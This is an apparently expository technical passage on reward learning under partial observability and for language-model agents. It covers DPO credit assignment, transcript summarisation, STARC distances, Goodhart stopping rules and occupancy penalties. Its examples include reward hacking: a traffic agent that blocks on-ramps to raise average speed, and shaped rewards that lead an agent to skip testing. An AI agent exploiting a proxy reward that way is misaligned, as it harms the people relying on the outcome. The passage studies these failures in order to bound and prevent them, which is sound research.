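Subramanian and colleagues note that even with a known model, planning in a POMDP for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the number of hidden states.

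Learning an unknown POMDP can be hard even with unlimited computing power. In the combination lock without clicks, for example, nothing reveals the hidden state (whether all the digits so far are correct) until the end. Zolnouri and Cayci cite general hardness results of this kind by Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues in 2016 and by Jin and colleagues in 2020.

Researchers avoid these worst cases by assuming that observations reveal enough about the hidden state. Du and colleagues assumed in 2019 that each observation can come from only one hidden state, as when every photograph shows a recognisable room. The agent still has to learn which photographs show the same room. Jin and colleagues allowed ambiguous observations, but assumed that different beliefs predict clearly different observation frequencies. The server meets this assumption because the light is on more often when a fault is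 more likely, but the lock doesn't because correct and incorrect digits look alike. Other work assumes that a few factors drive the dynamics.

These assumptions help a learner predict observations, which may not be enough to learn a reward. If two hidden states always produce the same observations, no record of observations and actions can distinguish them, even if people value them differently. For example, a form may accept a wrong address without any later sign of the mistake. The learner can then discover the mistake only through feedback from someone who knows the right address.

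Another option is to start from what a language model has learned about the world. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, give a language model a task description and ten recorded trajectories, and ask it to write a POMDP as a computer program. Their system computes beliefs with each candidate program, scores how well those beliefs explain the recorded observations, and sends the failures back to the language model so it can revise the program.

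On small grid worlds, block stacking and Minesweeper, the system matched a similar method that sees the true hidden states after each episode. It was competitive with standard deep reinforcement learning trained on 330 times as many online episodes. Performance improved with more capable language models and fell when the researchers withheld information about what things in the environment meant. These results have no guarantee behind them, and the trajectories included the rewards. The researchers also gave the language model a list of the variables that make up the hidden state, such as the agent's position and the object it carries. For the test-then-submit task, someone would have to add "tested" to that list.

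## Does treating the whole transcript as the state restore the guarantees for language-model agents?

The standard reply to worries about the Markov assumption in language models is to take the whole transcript as the state, which makes the process Markov by construction. An agent that can keep everything it has read and written may not need to estimate a hidden state. For example, nobody has to add a "tested" variable, because the transcript contains the command that ran the tests. This reply is only partly correct for an agent that acts on files, websites and people. It is correct for a model that answers a single prompt, though it creates so many states that some theorems become useless.

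### The token-level MDP

In the token-level MDP, the state is the prompt $x$ plus every token so far, and the action is the next token:

$$s_t=(x,y_0,\dots,y_{t-1}),\qquad a_t=y_t,\qquad s_{t+1}=(s_t,a_t).$$

The state needs to include more than the latest token. As Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model that has written "the quick brown" can't treat "brown" as its state, because that word contains too little information about what came before.

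All four Markov assumptions can hold when the state is the whole transcript. The dynamics are Markov because each action adds a token to the transcript. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) give the full score to the token that ends the response and 0 to every other token. The final state contains the entire response, so this reward is Markov however people judge the response, even if they prefer matching indentation. A demonstrator who knows only what is in the text acts on the state, and an evaluator who reads the whole response sees the state.

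### Preference learning without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model, and its original derivation treated each response as a single action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same method treating each token as an action.

They start from a common training objective, the total reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model before preference training. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most the model can expect from state $s$ onwards, penalties included, and let $s'$ be the state after adding token $a$. The best policy is then

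$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

This is the IRL formula for a noisy expert with a reference model added. If we sum it over a finished response $\tau$, the intermediate values cancel, and $V^*$ is 0 at the end:

$$\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=G(\tau)-V^*(s_0).$$

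Two responses to the same prompt share the starting state $s_0$, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels when people compare them. Write $\hat G_\pi(\tau)$ for the sum on the left with a trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$. The Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$\Pr(\tau\succ\tau')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat G_\pi(\tau)-\hat G_\pi(\tau'))}},$$

and DPO adjusts $\pi$ until these probabilities fit people's choices. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough network, the result is the best policy for the true scores under the same penalty.

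The trained model also provides a reward for each token, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. By the formula above, it equals the original reward after potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. To see whether these rewards are informative, Rafailov and colleagues inserted two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing a salary of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The trained model gave low rewards to the erroneous words, while the rewards for the other words barely changed. The researchers present this result, which rests on a handful of examples, as an early, qualitative sign that DPO can locate mistakes.

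### Every state has one history

In ordinary MDPs, different histories often lead to the same state, as when a robot arm reaches the same position by different movements. In the token-level MDP, each state contains its own history, so only one history can lead to it. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, calls such processes history-injective. Their states form a tree that branches from the prompt, even if a tool inserts unpredictable output, as long as the transcript records it.

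On a tree, comparisons of complete responses determine the total score but not the credit for each step. To show this, let $r$ and $r'$ be any two rewards with the same undiscounted total on every complete response. For each state $s$, add up how much more $r'$ has paid than $r$ on the way there:

$$\Phi(s)=\sum_{i<t}\big[r'(s_i,a_i)-r(s_i,a_i)\big].$$

This is a function of the state, because only one history leads to $s$. By construction,

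$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

so the two rewards differ only by potential shaping. $\Phi$ is 0 at the start, and it is 0 at the end because the totals are equal. One possible $r'$ pays nothing until the last token and then pays the full score. Shaping can therefore move all the reward to the last step, or to any other steps along the way.

There is less freedom over when to give a reward if different routes lead to the same state. Suppose two roads lead to the same junction, and a courier gets a reward of 1 on the first road and 0 on the second. A Markov reward can't postpone that 1 until after the junction, because the state is then the same whichever road the courier took.

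In the test-then-submit task, people who compare finished transcripts might score a tested submission at 1 and an untested one at 0. The learned reward could give 0 for the first test and 1 for submitting afterwards, or −100 for the test and 101 for submitting. Both total 1, so comparing finished transcripts can't distinguish them. Without discounting, the same policies are optimal under both rewards. With a discount of 0.9, testing and then submitting is worth $-100+0.9\times101=-9.1$ under the second reward, so the agent submits untested code. Anyone who used the second reward to monitor individual steps would also conclude that testing was a serious mistake.

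The same freedom can be useful, because a single reward at the end gives little information about which tokens contributed to it. Chan and colleagues divide the final score among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights. The shares add up to the original score, so they don't change which responses are best. In three settings, including dialogue, training became faster and more stable. But attention weights show which tokens affected the reward model's prediction, and these may not be the tokens that made the response good.

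### Too many states to visit

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt can lead to about $10^{47}$ states after ten steps. A computer that had generated a billion responses a second since the Big Bang would have produced about $4\times10^{26}$. Guarantees that require enough visits to every state, or whose bounds grow with the number of states, are therefore not useful for real language models.

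Neural networks don't have to revisit a state, because they apply what they learned from one text to similar ones. The theorem on imitation with log loss allows for this because its bound depends on the number of candidate policies instead of the number of states. But a network with a billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, so if we count every setting as a policy, the bound is uninformative until there are more than 11 billion demonstrations. Networks learn from far fewer. Explaining why requires assumptions about which functions they learn easily, which the Markov property doesn't provide.

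Matching occupancy measures also becomes much harder, because on a tree it means matching the probabilities of whole transcripts. Siboni gives an exact expression for how much two policies differ. The probability of reaching state $s_t$ under one policy, divided by its probability under the other, is

$$\frac{\Pr_{\pi'}(s_t)}{\Pr_{\pi}(s_t)}=\prod_{i<t}\frac{\pi'(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

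The environment's probabilities cancel because both policies reach $s_t$ by the same history. If one policy gives each token in a 1,000-token transcript a probability 1% higher than the other does, it is about 21,000 times as likely to produce that transcript.

This affects training whenever an algorithm reuses transcripts from an older version of the model. Han and Hu note that over long agent runs, the products of per-token probability ratios can span several orders of magnitude, so a few transcripts dominate the average. Standard methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) correct only for the current token, not for how the change in policy affects which states come up.

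Siboni compared both options in an artificial language with four tokens and responses of six tokens, where all averages can be computed exactly. In a test with a large policy change and a reward that depended on the last token, PPO's update was almost at right angles to the true gradient, with a cosine of 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The full correction removed the bias but raised the mean squared error of the estimated improvement from 0.30 to 2.90. Raising the product to the power 0.25 reduced the error to 0.20 and improved the cosine to 0.53. The exact correction is easy to compute on a tree, but applying only part of it is often better.

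### Which step deserves the credit?

Comparisons of finished transcripts don't determine how much credit each step should get, so training methods have to choose a definition of credit and estimate it. They often use a critic, a second network that predicts future reward from the transcript so far. A step gets credit if the prediction rises after it.

Treating each token as a step makes learning slow for agents. A conversation with ten messages of 500 tokens has 5,000 steps, and information about the outcome has to travel back through all of them. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) reports that one token-level method took more than ten days to converge on a task, while imitating the successful runs took less than a day. The paper's method uses two levels. The upper level treats each complete message as an action, and a critic learns to estimate its value. The lower level trains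 the model to write messages with high estimated values. This method needed about a hundredth as much interaction as methods such as PPO that learn only from fresh runs.

Critics can still go wrong when the outcome is far away. In *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026), the researchers stopped an agent partway through tasks in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. From each stopping point, they sampled several possible actions and ran the agent onwards repeatedly after each one. They compared a PPO critic's ranking of the actions with the ranking based on the results of these runs. The critic's ranking was reasonably accurate near the end of a task but close to chance far from the end. The critic had failed to learn small differences in value from rare, distant rewards. Its input was the history, so a missing state variable doesn't explain the result.

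Liu and colleagues' remedy, SCALE, also predicts the probability $p_t$ that the current agent will eventually succeed. The basic credit for a step is $p_{t+1}-p_t$. These credits add up to $z-p_0$, where $z$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so they are a form of potential shaping that divides the final outcome among the steps. SCALE combines the changes over several steps and gives them less weight when the predictions are unreliable.

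The table shows average scores over four attempts with the Qwen3-8B model on two tests of tool use:

| Training method | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.25% | 26.68% |
| SCALE using only one-step changes | 39.75% | 31.14% |
| SCALE without success credit | 46.25% | 43.97% |
| Full SCALE | 51.75% | 49.12% |

Crediting each step with only the immediate change in predicted success did worse than giving no success credit, probably because errors in two successive predictions can easily outweigh the real effect of one step.

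Even perfect predictions would not fully establish whether a step was good, because they depend on what the current agent does next. If that agent always gives up after running the tests, running them leads to certain failure and gets no positive credit, although it is the right first move. DPO's rewards instead measure a step against what the best policy would do next. Both definitions of a good step are legitimate, and people's comparisons of finished runs can't show which one to use.

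### What the transcript leaves out

An agent's environment has its own state, which the transcript may not match. For example, the transcript may show a file as it was ten minutes ago, although another agent has edited it since. The survey by Li and colleagues defines the reward as a function of the environment's hidden state and the agent's policy as a function of the history.

The transcript can still serve as a Markov state when the reward depends on things the agent can't see, if each action's reward is replaced by its expected value given the transcript. If the agent chooses actions using only the transcript, this expected value doesn't depend on its policy, so the reward function stays fixed during training. MDP theorems then apply if they allow as many states as there are possible transcripts.

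However, the averaged reward depends on both what people want and how the world usually behaves. Suppose saving a file earns 1, or −10 if it overwrites a colleague's changes. If there is a 10% chance of unseen changes, the expected reward for saving is $0.9-1=-0.1$, so the agent shouldn't save without checking. In a quieter project with a 2% chance, the expected reward is $0.98-0.2=0.78$. The transcript and people's values are the same in both projects, but the correct reward on transcripts differs. A learner with only this average can't tell how to adjust it when the project becomes busier. If other agents change their behaviour in response to this one, the probabilities may also shift during training.

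Random events also break the derivation of DPO. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that training with DPO on full trajectories could teach agents to explore optimally, but their derivation assumes that each state and action determine the next state. With unpredictable tool output, the model's token rewards add up to

$$G(\tau)-V^*(s_0)-\sum_t\big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb E[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t]\big).$$

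The last sum measures luck, and it doesn't cancel when people compare two runs.

For example, suppose a database upgrade earns 1 with probability 0.7 and loses 3 otherwise, while leaving the database alone earns 0. The upgrade loses 0.2 on average. But people who compare finished runs under the Bradley–Terry model prefer a successful upgrade to no upgrade 73% of the time and a failed one 5% of the time, so they choose the upgrade in $0.7\times0.731+0.3\times0.047\approx52.6\%$ of comparisons. The agent's action is the same in both kinds of run, so DPO fits this overall rate and makes upgrading more likely than it was under the reference model. A reward model that reads the whole transcript, including the tool's output, can learn the values 1 and −3 and average them correctly. The transcript contains enough information in this case, and DPO's error comes from using a formula that assumes deterministic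 transitions.

What evaluators miss causes further problems, since a file can be wrong without any trace in the transcript they read.

### When the transcript no longer fits

Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. Long tasks overflow it, so developers delete or summarise earlier parts, which can bring back aliasing. If the line showing that the tests ran is lost, tested and untested code look the same to the agent again.

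*The Complexity Trap* (2025) compares two ways to shorten the history. One hides old observations but keeps the agent's reasoning and actions, and the other has a language model summarise earlier turns. Hiding observations, the simpler method, was as efficient as summarising. In the testing task, it would keep the record that the agent ran the tests but could remove the result.

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, treat a summary $z_t$ as a belief state written in words. Let $Y_t$ stand for the facts that matter, in the sense that future rewards and observations depend on the history $H_t$ only through $Y_t$ and the agent's action. For rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, they prove that the average loss in achievable return is at most

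$$\frac{\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sup_k I(Y_k;H_k\mid z_k)}.$$

The term $I$ measures how much information about the relevant facts the full history adds to the summary. If the summary keeps everything relevant, $I$ is 0.

The bound is useful only when $I$ is very small. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns can already differ by at most 20, and the bound is below 20 only if $I$ is below 0.02 nats, about 3% of the information in one yes-or-no fact. Dropping a single fact that is equally likely to be true or false makes the bound 118. The difficulty is choosing which facts to keep, because the summariser can't reread the old text. Space is usually sufficient, since 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can encode more than 1,500 yes-or-no facts. Jeong and colleagues train the summariser with data in which the relevant facts are known, such as the answers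 to later questions, but a reward learner usually doesn't have a list of relevant facts.

Experiments on real tasks show that the quality of summaries matters. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) kept the coding agent fixed and changed only the model that summarised its history. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the success rate ranged from 49.0% with the worst of three summarisers to 55.5% with the best. The agent needed only about one summary per task.

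They also found that training on unsummarised transcripts doesn't reliably prepare an agent to work from summaries. A smaller model trained this way solved 52.5% of tasks without summaries but 48.2% with them, although summarising let it work for longer. For a larger model, summaries raised the rate from 58.3% to 62.5%. When they trained the larger model to write its own summaries and continue from them, it reached 66.4%. The same model reached 64.0% when it was trained and tested without summaries in a context window twice as large. A good summary can therefore be more useful than a long transcript that the model uses poorly.

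Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, train summaries to preserve behaviour. After each summary, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to its next tokens with those it would give if it still had the full history. Training penalises the difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They tested a model with 4 billion parameters on research questions (BrowseComp-Plus) and software tasks (SWE-bench Verified):

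| Context and training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens, no summaries, untrained | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| 32,000 tokens with summaries, untrained | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| 128,000 tokens, no summaries, trained on task success | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| 32,000 tokens with summaries, trained on task success | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| 32,000 tokens with summaries, RECAP | 62.8% | 51.1% |

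Here "untrained" means without the additional reinforcement learning. RECAP recovered most of the loss caused by summarising on the research questions and about half of it on the software tasks.

But a summary can preserve the agent's behaviour and still omit information that matters for the reward. If the agent ignores whether it has run the tests even when it has the full history, leaving that fact out of the summary doesn't change what it does. RECAP also rewards task success, which can correct the agent if the success measure is right. A reward model that reads only the summary has no similar signal to correct for the missing fact.

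Training a model to write its own summaries can also be unstable, because each update changes what the model will later read. *FoldAct* (2025) describes a cycle in which poor summaries lower the rewards, which worsens the policy and produces still poorer summaries, until training collapses. It adds separate rewards for keeping critical information and penalties for making information up.

### Reasoning with a deliberately small state

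Some methods limit the state from the start. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) introduces Delethink, in which a model reasons in chunks of, for example, 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the system clears the context and restarts with the prompt and a short passage from the end of that chunk. The model must learn to put everything it still needs into this passage, which the paper calls the "textual Markovian state". According to *InftyThink+* (2026), the benefit of Delethink is that it separates reasoning depth from context length.

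Splitting the reasoning into separate chunks can greatly reduce computation because attention compares each token with all earlier ones in the context. A single context of 80,000 tokens needs about 3.2 billion comparisons, while ten chunks of 8,000 tokens need about 0.32 billion. With fixed-size chunks, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the amount of reasoning instead of its square.

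This state is Markov for predicting what the model will write next, since the model has no other input. Whether it is also enough for the reward depends on the goal. If people care only whether the final answer to a math problem is correct, the prompt and the answer are enough. If they care whether the model considered a safer method before choosing a risky one, the relevant sentence may have dropped out of the context several chunks earlier. The context could then be identical whether or not the model met the goal, so a reward model that reads only the last chunk can't distinguish the two cases.

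## Do limits on the harm from an imperfect reward still hold?

Even a reward model that takes the whole history as input learns from limited data, so it will be slightly wrong. A second group of theorems limits how much an agent can lose by maximising such a reward. In the simplest case, the learned reward $\hat R$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward $R$ for every state and action. Each policy's return under $\hat R$ is then within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of its true return, so the best policy under $\hat R$ has a true return at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimum. With a discount of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate prove that other standard measures of the difference between two rewards also limit the difference in returns.

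The raw difference between two rewards is a poor guide to harm, though. Doubling a reward changes its values but not how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders.

### Measuring how far two rewards disagree

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that ignore irrelevant differences. To compute one of them, fix some policy, such as choosing actions at random, and let $V$ be its value function under $R$. Then replace the reward with

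$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]-V(s),$$

which measures how much better action $a$ is than what the fixed policy does on average. Potential shaping drops out of this expression. Next, divide the result by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), so that scale drops out too. The STARC distance $D(R,\hat R)$ is half the distance between the two standardised rewards. Skalse and Abate used this scale, from 0 for identical rankings of policies to 1 for opposite ones, to measure errors in IRL. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all rewards are about 0.5 apart.

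In the earlier example with two servers, suppose the agent makes a single choice. Restarting the failed server earns 1, and restarting A earns an extra 0.01 because it is quicker. A learned reward matches the true one except that it subtracts 0.01 for restarting A. The distance between the two rewards is about 0.01.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every environment has a constant $U$ such that, whenever $\hat R$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

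$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,D(R,\hat R).$$

They also prove a matching lower bound. For some pair of policies that $\hat R$ ranks this way, the loss is at least a positive constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

In random environments with 32 states, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures. The distance is harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated reaching task, a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate from sampling was 0.90. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly but were far too inaccurate to use in the bound.

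### Low error on the data

A reward learner can't compute its distance from a reward it doesn't know. What it can hope to control is its average error on data like its training data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, relate the two for language models. Let $P_\pi$ be the distribution of prompts and responses under the trained policy and $P_{\text{data}}$ the distribution behind the reward model's training data. Then

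$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\le\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2(P_\pi\|P_{\text{data}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat R-R)^2\big]},\qquad \chi^2(P\|Q)=\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}-1.$$

The first factor is large if the policy often does things that are rare in the data.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one harmful response makes up 0.01% of the data. The reward model scores this response 1 instead of 0 and is otherwise perfect. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001, but a policy trained with this reward model may give the harmful response every time. The first factor in the bound is then 100 and the second is 0.01, so the bound allows an error of 1, which equals the actual error.

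Fluri and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that this problem is general. A low enough average error guarantees low regret, meaning a small loss compared with the best policy. But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions permit high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

Both halves of the result follow from how thinly the data are spread. If every state-action pair has a frequency of at least $q$ in the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error in any one pair is at most $\varepsilon/q$. But if there are 10,000 separate ways to do badly, at least one of them has a frequency of 0.0001 or less in any dataset.

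### When to stop optimising

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimising a proxy (an imperfect stand-in for the true reward) often helps at first and then hurts. In the polytope of occupancy measures, each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Return is linear in occupancy, so a reward defines a direction, and its best policy is at the corner farthest in that direction.

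Training on $\hat R$ starts inside the polytope and moves roughly in the direction of $\hat R$. If the angle between $\hat R$ and $R$ is below 90°, the true return rises. When training reaches a wall of the polytope, it follows the wall in whatever direction still raises the proxy return, and that direction may lower the true return.

Suppose we know that the angle is at most $\theta$, ignoring parts of the rewards that no change of policy can affect. A step from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is then safe for every possible true reward if and only if

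$$\frac{\hat J(\pi')-\hat J(\pi)}{\|d_{\pi'}-d_\pi\|}\;\ge\;\sin\theta\;\|\hat R\|.$$

The left side is the increase in proxy return per unit of distance. If the step makes an angle $\phi$ with $\hat R$, it equals $\|\hat R\|\cos\phi$, and the angle between the step and the true reward could be as large as $\phi+\theta$. The condition keeps that sum at or below 90°. With $\theta=30°$, training should stop when the proxy return rises less than half as fast as it would on a step straight towards $\hat R$.

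Karwowski and colleagues tested this on 30,400 combinations of small environments and rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The proxies were blends of the true reward with another random one, so the 19.3% figure is weak evidence of how often learned rewards fail this way. The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle. If the true angle exceeds that limit, stopping early may not protect the agent at all.

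### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes much less about the proxy. The proxy only needs a correlation of $r>0$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a trusted policy $\pi_b$ visits. Elsewhere it can be wrong by any amount. A learned reward qualifies if it is accurate on data from the trusted policy. For example, if its mean squared error there is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9.

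Let $\rho_\pi$ be the occupancy measure rescaled to sum to 1. For each reward, let a policy's gain be the rise in average reward over $\pi_b$, measured in standard deviations of that reward under $\pi_b$. If $\pi$ does nothing that $\pi_b$ never does, then

$$\text{gain}_R(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{gain}_{\hat R}(\pi)-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\rho_\pi\|\rho_{\pi_b})}\Big).$$

To prove this, we standardise both rewards and subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. Under $\pi_b$, the remainder has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much a change in occupancy can raise the remainder's mean. So the agent should maximise the proxy return minus a penalty for changing its occupancy measure from that of $\pi_b$.

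Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty with a more common one on changes in action probabilities. In their traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and an agent without any penalty used its cars to block motorway on-ramps so that everyone already on the motorway could drive fast. In the other two simulations below, the proxies left out the political cost of some pandemic restrictions and put the cost of insulin ahead of a patient's health. The table shows median true returns, in thousands for traffic and glucose, with the $\chi^2$ version of each penalty:

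| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, action penalty | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome, as when a patient gets slightly too little insulin every time. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad class based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement. The comparison overstates how well every method works, because each row with a penalty uses the strength that gave the best true return, and a designer normally couldn't measure the true return.

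In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train against the worst reward with the given correlation. Writing $g$ for the proxy gain, they prove that the true gain is at least $rg-\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$. With $r=0.9$, $\chi^2=1$ and $g=0.8$, the guaranteed gain is 0.46, compared with 0.40 from the earlier bound. But both bounds are positive exactly when $g$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so the sharper one doesn't certify any additional policy as an improvement.

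### When the agent sees only observations

All four approaches rely on the fact that a policy affects its expected return only through its occupancy measure over Markov states. An agent that acts on observations still has an occupancy measure over the hidden states. By the equivalence theorem for policies with memory, it lies inside the original polytope. Any limit on absolute loss that holds throughout the polytope therefore holds for this agent too, if the true reward is Markov in the hidden states. (If the learned reward reads the current observation, we have to count that observation as part of the state.)

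Limits on relative loss are less robust. Suppose the agent in the server example can't tell which server has failed. It can choose only the probability $p$ of restarting A, so its true return is $0.5+0.01p$. Under the learned reward, its return is $0.5-0.01p$, so it always restarts B. It loses only 0.01, as expected when the two rewards are 0.01 apart. But its achievable returns now run only from 0.50 to 0.51, so it loses the full width of that range, while the STARC bound still divides by the old range of 1.

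A small distance is also no longer necessary. Suppose another learned reward gives −1 for restarting the failed server but correctly adds 0.01 for restarting A. Its distance from the true reward is almost 1. But for the agent that can't see the failure, the return under this reward is $-0.5+0.01p$, which ranks every available policy correctly. Skalse and colleagues prove their theorems for MDPs and suggest studying other kinds of environment. Skalse later listed this as an open problem for reward learning in general.

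In practice, the stopping rule and the occupancy penalty also require the agent to measure changes in occupancy over hidden states, which it can't see. Measuring them over single observations instead isn't safe. The learner that always restarted the wrong server had the same observation frequencies as the expert, so a penalty based on those frequencies would be zero. Whole histories are a safe substitute if both policies act only on the recorded history. By the argument that justified matching beliefs, $\chi^2$ over histories is then at least as large as $\chi^2$ over hidden states, so the penalty may be too large but never too small.

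### When the true reward depends on the past

Even the limits on absolute loss can fail if the true reward isn't Markov in the states we use. This happens in the test-then-submit task when the state is the screen and the trusted policy tests once and then submits. Under this policy, testing always earns 0 and submitting always earns 1. A proxy that always gives 1 for submitting therefore has a correlation of exactly 1 with the true reward, so the penalty disappears.

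An agent that submits at once raises its proxy return from 0.9 to 1. The trusted policy also submits from that screen, so the inequality of Laidlaw and colleagues would imply an equal rise in the true return, but the true return falls from 0.9 to 0. If the "tested" bit is added to the state, the theorem no longer applies to the new policy, because the trusted policy never submits untested code.

Some goals have no true per-step reward, so a learned reward's distance from it is undefined. When people wanted matching indentation in two files, the best-fitting Markov reward treated tabs and spaces alike. A learned reward can match that best fit exactly, at a distance of 0, and the agent may still mix the styles every time. The largest error in the learned score of any complete trajectory does limit the loss. If no score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the policy with the highest learned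 score loses at most $2\varepsilon$, whatever parts of the trajectory the true goal depends on.

### What histories recover, and at what price

When histories are treated as states, the true reward is Markov again, and all four approaches apply to episodes of limited length. In the server example, the agent that can't see the failure has the same history in both cases. Averaged over the two cases, the true reward is 0.51 for restarting A and 0.50 for restarting B, while the first learned reward is 0.49 for A and 0.50 for B. The distance between the two rewards is now 1, which correctly reflects that they rank the agent's options in opposite order.

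A common penalty for language models, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and trusted models' action probabilities, is also better justified than it seemed. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it is the same as a penalty on the KL divergence between the models' occupancies when exactly one sequence of actions leads to each state, as in a text written token by token. But their guarantee needs $\chi^2$ divergence, which can be enormous when the KL divergence is small. If the trusted model gives a response a probability of one in a billion and the new model gives it one in a thousand, that response adds about 0.014 to the KL divergence and 1,000 to $\chi^2$.

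Such numbers are hard to avoid over long histories because small changes multiply, as they did for the probabilities of whole transcripts. If $\chi^2$ is only 0.01 at each step, $1+\chi^2$ over whole histories again reaches about 21,000 after 1,000 steps. The bound of Tang and colleagues then multiplies the reward model's error by 145. With scores between 0 and 1 and a typical error of 0.05, it allows a mistake of 7, although the mistake can't exceed 1. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the occupancy bound guarantees an improvement only if the proxy score rises by more than 20 standard deviations. A score between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 can't rise by more than four standard deviations.

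The constant $U$ in the STARC bound can also grow with the number of responses. Suppose a model chooses one of $N$ responses, half of them worth 1 and half worth 0, and the learned reward is exact except that it gives one bad response 1.01. The model will choose that response and get a true reward of 0 instead of 1, but the STARC distance between the two rewards is only about $1/\sqrt N$. So $U$ must be at least about $\sqrt N$, which is more than $10^{23}$ for the $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. A version of the distance that uses the largest error instead of the sum of squares avoids this growth, but the learner then has to be accurate on every text.

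### Keeping every reward that fits

The bounds so far start from one learned reward and an assumed limit on its error. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole set $\mathcal R$ of rewards that are consistent with the feedback. If $\mathcal L(R,x)$ is the loss from decision $x$ when the true reward is $R$, they choose

$$x^*\in\arg\min_x\;\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\;\mathcal L(R,x).$$

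The resulting worst-case loss measures how much the remaining uncertainty about the reward matters for this decision. The loss can be small even when that uncertainty is large, for example if the same policy is optimal for every reward in the set.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return under any reward consistent with the feedback, then uses the midpoint as its estimate. The error is therefore at most half the range. In a small driving example with six pieces of feedback, the possible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated 0.20, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary consistent reward could have led to an error of 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the six pieces of feedback don't settle which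 policy is better.

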